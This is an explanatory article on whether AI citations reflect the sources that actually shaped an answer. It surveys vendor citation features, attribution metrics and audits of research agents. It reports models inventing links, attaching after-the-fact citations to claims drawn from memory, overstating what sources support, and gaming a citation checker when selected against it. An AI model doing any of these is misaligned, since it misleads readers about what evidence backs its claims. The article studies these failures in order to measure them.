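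Finally, developers can train a model to cite better. Most of the training methods that Abbas and colleagues list reward citations that support the claim. One exception, SelfCite, rewards a citation if removing the cited text makes the answer less likely and the cited text alone keeps it likely, which is closer to testing whether the text influenced the answer. Several recent search agents learned only from rewards for correct answers, and Khan and Bhuyan found that this did not make the agents' citations more faithful.

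### What deployed systems promise

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Citations*, describes a combination of model-written markers and copied quotations. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and the model writes citations in a fixed format. Software then converts these into the quoted text and its location, given as a range of characters in plain text or pages in a PDF. The May 2026 version guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic had removed that sentence by November, but a separate Anthropic guide still guarantees that the feature won't cite documents or locations that the developer did not provide.

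A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence, and some claims may have no pointer. Developers who ask for a list of facts must check that each has a value and a citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither. They can give each document a title and background notes, which the model can read but can't cite, so a claim from those notes will have no citation or will cite a different text.

OpenAI's web search tool logs when the model searches, opens a page, or looks for text within one. The log usually includes the search queries. Each citation gives a web address, a title, and a position in the answer. Developers can also request the full list of addresses that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A page may have shaped the answer without being cited. The record only connects a piece of the answer to an address, although OpenAI describes the marked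 positions in one of its interfaces as places where the sources "were used".

Google provides similar links for its Gemini models, and people could easily misread them. In Google's example, the model writes "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", and the citation links this sentence to an Al Jazeera page. Google's sample code prints the sentence under the label "Cited text", although the words are the model's own and the example response doesn't include the text of the page. Google's *GroundingMetadata* reference also describes a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each source's support of a claim, but the list of scores is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

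| Service | What a citation links to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Citations | Quoted text and its location in a supplied document | A claim may have no citation |
| OpenAI's web search | A web address and title | Does not identify the supporting passage |
| Google Search with Gemini | A web address and title | Does not identify the supporting passage |

None of the three companies' documentation describes a test of whether a cited source influenced the claim.

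### Search agents and the trail they leave

Since 2025, many systems have replaced the single search with agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose their next action. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that divides a question among several subagents. Each subagent runs its own searches and summarizes what it finds. The lead agent writes a report largely from these summaries, and a separate citation agent then goes through the finished report and the documents to decide where citations belong.

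An agent that takes more steps produces a longer log, but the log doesn't necessarily link each claim to its source. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that agent logs list queries, retrieved papers and executed code, which helps a developer see what the system did. The logs do not record how the system got from the evidence to its conclusions.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the points where the trail breaks in three open-source research systems. They compared each agent's sentences with the material that the agent had received, and sorted the mistakes into four types. Suppose an agent receives one note with a citation, "Exports rose 4%", and another without one, "Prices fell". It could make these mistakes:

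- writing "Exports rose 6%", which neither note supports (a hallucination)
- writing "Prices fell", which relies on a note without a source
- writing "Exports rose 4%" but leaving out the citation
- combining two cited notes but citing only one of them

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that extracted snippets from single documents made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets. The researcher agent, which combined material from several documents into notes, made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences. The orchestrator, which wrote the final report, made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, but Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to it. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In another system, the final report sometimes cited internal notes, which readers could not open, instead of documents.

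The 84.7% figure may exaggerate the orchestrator's role. Hirsch and colleagues traced each faulty sentence backwards from the final report and stopped at the first agent that had made a mistake. If the researcher agent invented a number and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, only the orchestrator's mistake would be counted. The classification was also done by a language model, which agreed with human judges on 76% of 50 sentences.

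To fix this, they gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims supported by their cited sources rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The first improvement is uncertain because that measure has standard errors of about four points, but the second is more convincing.

Summaries can also lose information about how reliable a source is. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) contains 100 scenarios about invented subjects, in each of which several web pages repeat a claim from one weak source. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified the weak origin in 97 scenarios. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3. A reader of the final answer could not have known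 that the system had identified the problem but failed to pass it on.

### Checking a claim without the model

Despite these gaps, a source lets readers check the answer themselves. An employee who doubts the 90 days can read clause 12 without access to the model or any knowledge of how it works. Testing an attention weight requires the model's internal values, which users of commercial models usually can't get. Even a successful test would show only why the model wrote "90 days", and the employee would still need the contract to check whether that is true.

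Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that people can edit the stored text. If clause 7 is out of date, the company can correct it in the index without retraining the model.

To check a citation, the reader needs the text that the model received. A web address is weaker evidence than a stored passage, because the page may have changed since the search. A short quotation is easier to check than a whole document but may leave out an important condition, so the reader also needs the surrounding text.

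Several citations may also amount to only one piece of evidence. In one of Jiao and colleagues' scenarios, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of an invented town called Veramoor, but all the pages took the date from one anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. GPT-4o mini described the date as widely documented. A reader who checked each page for the date would find it, and would discover the problem only by tracing the pages' sources back to the post.

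## Checking whether cited sources support the answer

An employee can check one citation by opening the contract and reading clause 12, but researchers comparing systems over thousands of citations need a fixed definition of support and a quick way to apply it.

### The attribution standard

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that later citation tests build on. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if the system supplies a passage with it and an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this passage, [statement]."

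In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. Annotators first expand the answer so that it makes sense on its own: Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The statement counts as supported because a reader can work out his age from these dates, even though the source doesn't give it.

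How much a reader may add to what a source says is a matter of judgment. For example, a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

AIS measures whether a source supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the Wikipedia paragraph had the wrong birth year, a wrong age calculated from it would pass. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to separate tests.

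### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into two scores in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. In their benchmark, ALCE, systems must answer questions from a collection of 100-word passages and cite the passages they rely on. Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages together fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and are relevant to it.

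Let φ(P, s) be 1 if passages P support sentence s and 0 if they don't, and let C be the set of passages cited for s. A sentence has a recall of 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1. A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the others can do so without it:

$$\phi(c,s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

Here is an invented answer about the supplier contract, with three sentences and four citations:

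| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can end the contract with 90 days' written notice. | Clause 12 (90 days' notice); clause 15 (notice must be in writing) | 1 | 1; 1 |
| It must return the supplier's equipment. | Clause 20 (return of equipment); clause 7 (30 days' notice for one service) | 1 | 1; 0 |
| It owes no cancellation fee. | None | 0 | – |

Clauses 12 and 15 each support only part of the first sentence, and both are needed to support all of it, so both count as precise. Clause 7 adds nothing to the second sentence, so it counts as imprecise. Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 3/4, or 0.75.

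Suppose the system had cited only clause 12 for the first sentence. That sentence would score 0 on recall, and its citation 0 on precision, because clause 12 doesn't require the notice to be in writing. Both totals would fall to 1/3. A citation that supports most of a sentence therefore gets the same score as a citation to the wrong document.

A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore score the answer's fluency and correctness as well.

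### Software in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues computed φ with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to check entailment, meaning whether one text follows from another. Its outputs matched human judgments on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions.

The averages were much closer than those figures suggest, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On one set of factual questions, human judges gave ChatGPT a citation recall of 74.7 and the checker gave it 75.3. The checker is therefore better at comparing systems than at judging a single citation. It also can't detect partial support, as people can, and Gao and colleagues say this lowers its precision scores.

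The checker's scores become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the checker scored highest for recall. Recall rose by 8.6 points according to the checker, but by only 4.6 according to human judges. Developers who train models to satisfy a checker could face the same problem.

Newer tests often use a general language model as the judge. Some score each claim within a sentence separately, as the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the judge can rate a claim as partly supported. It also decides separately whether the claim is true, and its instructions forbid it to use extra sources to make up for a bad citation.

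### Missing and invented sources

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used human judges to examine Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Later audits distinguish more kinds of failure. The simplest is an answer with no usable source. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied news answers with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025, then rated them. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

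Much of Gemini's result came from missing links. It gave no link to a specific article or video in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited claims to a source incorrectly or in a way nobody could check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed several points to CBC News, but none of the five links it supplied went to CBC.

The wording of the questions may have inflated that 54%. Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suspects Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without finding anything it had published. The assistants had also improved since an earlier BBC study. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had fallen from 51% to 37%.

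Some links in the answers the EBU study examined led to pages that had never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed an invented link to its site would think it had quietly deleted an article.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often ten models and research agents invent links. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classified it as invented if the archive had no copy of the page. Otherwise, they classified the page as real but gone. By this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 3.0% of its links, OpenAI's deep research agent 3.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent 13.3%.

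The method counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. Measurement errors can matter a great deal when the true rate is low. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found that about 0.14% of the references in 50 surveys of language-model research were fabricated. Its first version had reported 17% because of mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

Retrieval should reduce invented links because it gives the system real addresses to cite, but a model with search can still write an address that it never retrieved. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access gave valid addresses 40% to 70% of the time, while GPT-4 with a search engine invented none. Rao and colleagues, however, found invented links from all ten systems they tested, eight of which they classed as search-augmented models and two as deep research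 agents.

Checking links before showing them helps more. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for this, the share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

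A citation can link to a working page on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an AI-written investment report stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the government's case page. The timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

Medical answers have the same problem. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 questions, using software to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something their sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers had at least one such statement.

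Those two figures suggest that the failures cluster. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of failing, only 17% of five-statement answers would have no failures. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has reason to check the others.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% for research reports, depending on the system. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. They separately checked whether each link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts. A language model made the last two judgments. The table gives the share of citations that passed for seven of the models.

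| Model | Link works | Same topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on factual support than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so newer models do not always cite better. Checking only whether the links work would not reveal this, because nearly all of them do.

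The test is stricter than ALCE in some ways. A citation fails when the judge is uncertain. The test also scores each citation separately, so clauses 12 and 15 would probably both fail on the sentence about written notice. It also applies each citation to every uncited sentence before it in the same passage. Some of the failures may therefore come from the scoring rules.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. The researchers think the models confuse facts when they have too much material. Longer research may also produce more sentences that combine several sources, which this test would penalise.

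Retrieval can still improve support if it happens before the model writes. Gao and colleagues compared answers ChatGPT wrote with five passages in its input to answers it wrote from memory. For the answers from memory, software attached the closest passage to each sentence afterward. Citation recall was 73.6 with the passages and 26.7 from memory. The correctness scores were nearly the same, at 40.4 and 38.3, so many of the unsupported sentences were probably true.

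### Conclusions that go further than their sources

Partial support is harder to detect because the reader finds something relevant on the cited page. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence allows. In one example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than another. A paper it cited found that this method did better in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed that it scored lower on an automatic test.

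For each conclusion, one model searches all the report's cited documents for evidence in favour, and another searches them for evidence that contradicts or limits it. A third compares the conclusion with everything found and gives it a score from 1, for no overstatement, to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading and a score of 4 or more severe. On the largest of their four sets of questions, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system, the results were:

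| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents. These percentages apply only to a report's main conclusions, which are more likely to go beyond the sources than a sentence that repeats a date, so they can't be compared directly with those from the other audits.

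Retrieving more documents does not seem to prevent overstatement. Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT systems and overstated the most. But within each system, the number of documents cited had almost no relation to the score, so the difference between systems probably comes from how each one writes.

### When support is enough

An answer can have perfect recall and precision even if the model post-rationalised it, so these measures don't establish faithfulness. Abbas and colleagues found that entailment checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers the model gave from memory. Singha Roy and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The model may have seen extracts from the others in the search results, but the rest of an unopened page can't have influenced the report during that search, even if it supports the claim.

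Still, a reader who wants to know only whether a claim is true may just need a trustworthy source that supports it. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim but did not influence the model to make it. Their argument is too strong when the source is a contract, because a contract is the authority on its own terms. It is more persuasive for the open web, where some page will agree with almost any claim. If a system picks a page because it matches an answer already written, the reader may never see the pages that disagree. Searching for contrary evidence, as Singha Roy and colleagues do within a report's own sources, reduces that risk without requiring anyone to know what influenced the model.

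The reader also has to judge whether the source is reliable. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which is about health information, distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. In the EBU study, Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports, and Perplexity presented a satirical column about Tesla owners as fact. Either source could support the claim it was cited for and still be unreliable. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source.

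## Editing the retrieved passages to see which source was used

Clause 12 supports the answer "90 days" whether the model read the number there or had already learned it in training. To find out which happened, researchers edit the passages in one of two main ways, ask the question again and see what changes.

Planting tests the citation marker by copying a few words of the model's answer into a passage that the model did not cite, such as adding "90 days' written notice" to a clause about parking. If the citation then moves from clause 12 to the parking clause, the model is probably choosing citations by matching words. Substitution changes the fact in every passage, as in the earlier example of Bonn, to test where the answer came from. If the whole contract now gives 60 days, an answer of 60 came from the passages, and an answer of 90 probably came from parametric memory.

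### Planting the model's own words

Wallat and colleagues tried planting on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took short statements the model had given a citation for, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of another passage, and ran the model again.

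The model cited the other passage for the statement in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the 30% to 37% of runs in which the new answer no longer contained the old statement.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model post-rationalised up to 57% of its citations, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57% is how often the model cited a decoy in the condition where decoys worked best, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers without planted words. They also ran no control, so it is unclear how often the edit itself, rather than the planted words, changed what the model cited.

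### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan added a control in September 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. Their test has three steps:

1. The model answers from five passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. Software picks four consecutive words from a sentence, choosing the four with the most characters, and adds them to the end of another passage.
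3. The model answers again. Software finds the new sentence that best matches the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

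For the control, they ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted the result:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

The table shows why the subtraction matters, using the results on Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the words | With the words | Without them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
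| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 points |
| Taken from a different question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |

The control in the top row has to be zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. The control for passages from a different question needed new runs. Across all models and datasets, the models cited such a passage without planted words in 17 of 7,625 runs.

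The model was already citing all of the passages behind the 84.1% in the last row before anyone planted words in them, so that figure is not strong evidence of post-rationalisation. The edit only disturbed some of the answers enough for the citation to disappear. The raw rates ran from 79% to 90% across the four datasets, and the effect was negative on all of them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim itself, planting words in these passages did have an effect, of 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues also counted citations for the particular statement, so their 55% does not have this problem.

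Khan and Bhuyan also object to excluding runs in which the old statement did not reappear. In their controls, the same four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers with nothing planted, so the repetition shows only that the model repeated itself. Excluding runs also raises the rate of moved citations. In the random condition, Wallat and colleagues found 116 moved citations in 936 runs, or 12%. As a share of all 1,344 questions whose passages they altered, the rate is 8.6%.

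### Agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. The table shows the effect of planting words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
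| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (answers from web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did detectably better than the original model, and R-Search did slightly but significantly worse on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising, since an agent that cites the wrong passage still gets its full reward if the answer is right. However, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 percentage points or more, so a drop from the original 14% rate on Natural Questions to 9% might have gone unnoticed.

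The agents had learned to run several searches of their own, but in this test they received five fixed passages. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again. The results therefore don't show how well the agents cite when they choose their own evidence.

The low rates on RAGTruth suggest that a model's rate on one dataset shouldn't be quoted as its rate in general. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and its answers are longer, but the experiment can't show which difference matters.

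### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan call roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia-based questions unfaithful. But the model's original citation for Heath Ledger was to an article that supports the claim and may well have been its source. The planted words moved the citation to another passage, which shows that wording can determine which passage the model cites, but not that the name came from memory. The model could have read "Heath Ledger" in the article both times, then cited whichever passage best matched its sentence.

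The model could even have used the planted words. After the edit, the cartoon summary contains "Heath Ledger plays the", and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage might count as following the prompt, and that they have not checked by hand how often this is the case.

A citation that stays in place does not prove faithfulness either, since the model may have settled on its answer first and then added a source to fit. Some evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing are separate processes. According to Abbas and colleagues, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose citations by shallow rules, in parallel with producing the answer.

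### Changing the fact in every passage

Researchers first used substitution to test models' answers, before citations were common. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked the model whom the United States had fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany.

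They measured reliance on memory with a ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although the edit also causes some of them. For example, when a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

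In a family of models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose with size, from below 15% to at least 50% on questions whose answers the models had seen in training. Models trained with less relevant passages also relied more on memory, presumably because they had learned that the passage often didn't help. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

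Each model received only one passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less reliance on memory in a model that trained with many passages and could compare them all. The model's ratio was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a set of trivia questions.

### How often cited answers come from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied substitution to cited answers in November 2026. They asked a model 800 factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and looked for a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that gave neither value and excluded values that also appeared in the question.

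In one case the altered passages gave 1952 as the date of *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model wrote 1977, the true date, but cited three of the passages. In another case it faithfully repeated the passages' false claim that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
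| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The share of claims that came from memory rises with size among the Qwen models, but most of the evidence for this comes from the smallest and largest ones. Llama's rate was almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model, so training matters at least as much as size. Claims from memory were a small minority in every model, but readers could seldom recognise them by a missing citation in the four larger models' answers.

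These rates are well below the 57% from the planting test because the two tests measure different things. If a model reads a date in one passage and then cites another that contains the same words, it fails the planting test but passes the substitution test. A model that recalls the date and cites the best matching passage can pass the planting test but fail the substitution test.

### How the edit affects the result

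Abbas and colleagues found that models answered from memory more often when dates were moved further. With a change of 2 to 5 years, the 7B Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. The rate rose to 8.2% with the usual change of 18 to 40 years and to 16.3% with a change of 120 to 200 years. For the 14B model, the three rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject 1820 as the date of a film from 1977, and the rejection is little evidence of whether the model had used the original passage. The small changes are therefore the best guide to ordinary use, although Abbas and colleagues tried them on only these two models.

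The 7B model's rate also depended on the number of example answers in the prompt, rising from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no significant difference.

The 14B model often repeated the false value from the altered passages but questioned it, a response the test had not allowed for. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave 2029, as the passages did, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be a mistake. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, it gave both the false value and the true one and objected to the source. The 7B model did this once, and the smaller Qwen models never did.

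Abbas and colleagues count these 140 answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither choice is quite right, because these answers contain information from both sources and state that the two conflict. That is better for a reader than an answer that makes the correction without mentioning the conflict, or one that confidently gives "2029".

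An error in the first version of the test had a larger effect. The software changed dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" was edited to place the games in 2029, the model could still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly count that answer as coming from memory. Human annotators found the problem when they disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them because of this error.

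After Abbas and colleagues edited the titles and excluded questions that contained the value, the 7B model's rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2%, the 1.5B model's from 12.4% to 6.5%, and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%. Even the corrected test may miss indirect clues, since a phrase such as "four years after the London games" would still let a model work out the true date from the passage.

### Whether a citation checker notices

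A developer would like to identify claims that come from the model's memory without editing documents and rerunning the model. Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment checker, the kind of software that scores citation recall and precision, could do this. They treated low support from the retrieved passages as a sign that a claim came from memory.

To measure success they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen memory claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen passage claim, with ties counting as half:

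$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{memory}}>s_{\text{passage}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{memory}}=s_{\text{passage}})$$

Suppose two memory claims score 0.8 and 0.4, and three passage claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Matching each memory claim with each passage claim gives six pairs. The memory claim has the higher score in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how rare memory claims are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

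The checker's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 for all six models, no better than chance. Three other checkers did little better, and the average over all four was 0.53. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, which produces citations that agree with the claim.

That explanation holds for ordinary use but not for the experimental result, because the edits had removed the true value from every passage. For the 7B model, none of the 35 claims made from memory cited a passage containing the stated value, while 96.5% of the claims drawn from the cited passage did. Searching the cited passages for the stated values would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers failed here because of their own weakness at detecting a wrong date.

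### What the model already knew

Abbas and colleagues also asked the 7B model the questions without any passages. It could produce the value for 220 of the claims, and 13.2% of these came from memory when the altered passages were present. Of the 205 claims whose value it could not produce, six (2.9%) came from memory. Other details in a passage may have helped the model recall these values, and a few labels are wrong. For example, the software labeled one claim as coming from memory because it found "1982" inside "1982–83".

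The model was therefore more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it had memorized the fact, but even then it followed the altered passage in 191 of the 220 cases.

The original passages did not necessarily produce those 191 answers. A model may follow a passage that contradicts its memory and still answer from memory when the passage agrees. If the model recalled 2007 for the iPhone and the passages also gave 2007, the answer could have come from memory, even though the model answered 1967 once the passages were edited to say so. Substitution would still attribute the original answer to the passages.

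The opposite mistake is also possible. As in the Bonn example, a model may use a passage that agrees with its memory but reject the edited version, and the test would then attribute the claim to memory alone. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their test measures resistance to contradicting evidence. How often each mistake occurs is unknown, so the true share of claims from memory could be higher or lower than the measured share.

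### Evidence from larger models

All the models in these citation experiments except Command R+ had fewer than 16 billion parameters. Researchers have tested much larger models on conflicts between memory and documents, but measured answers, summaries and acknowledgements of influence, not citations to retrieved passages.

Large models usually follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one sentence with a wrong answer before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models had not known many of the correct answers, but they repeated the wrong one almost as often when the question was about the most popular third of the subjects.

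Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about 85% of the time after first giving their own answers. Instructions mattered more. When Jeripity Venkata told the three models to use only the document, they always followed it, but they followed the document only 6% to 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. How often a model answers from memory therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

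In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models harder questions that all of them could reliably answer, along with documents that argued for a wrong answer. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the others did. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the models practical writing tasks based on such documents. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so the 14B Qwen model's ability to object does not protect readers well against believable errors. When reasoning about the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models also identified conflicts that they left out of their answers.

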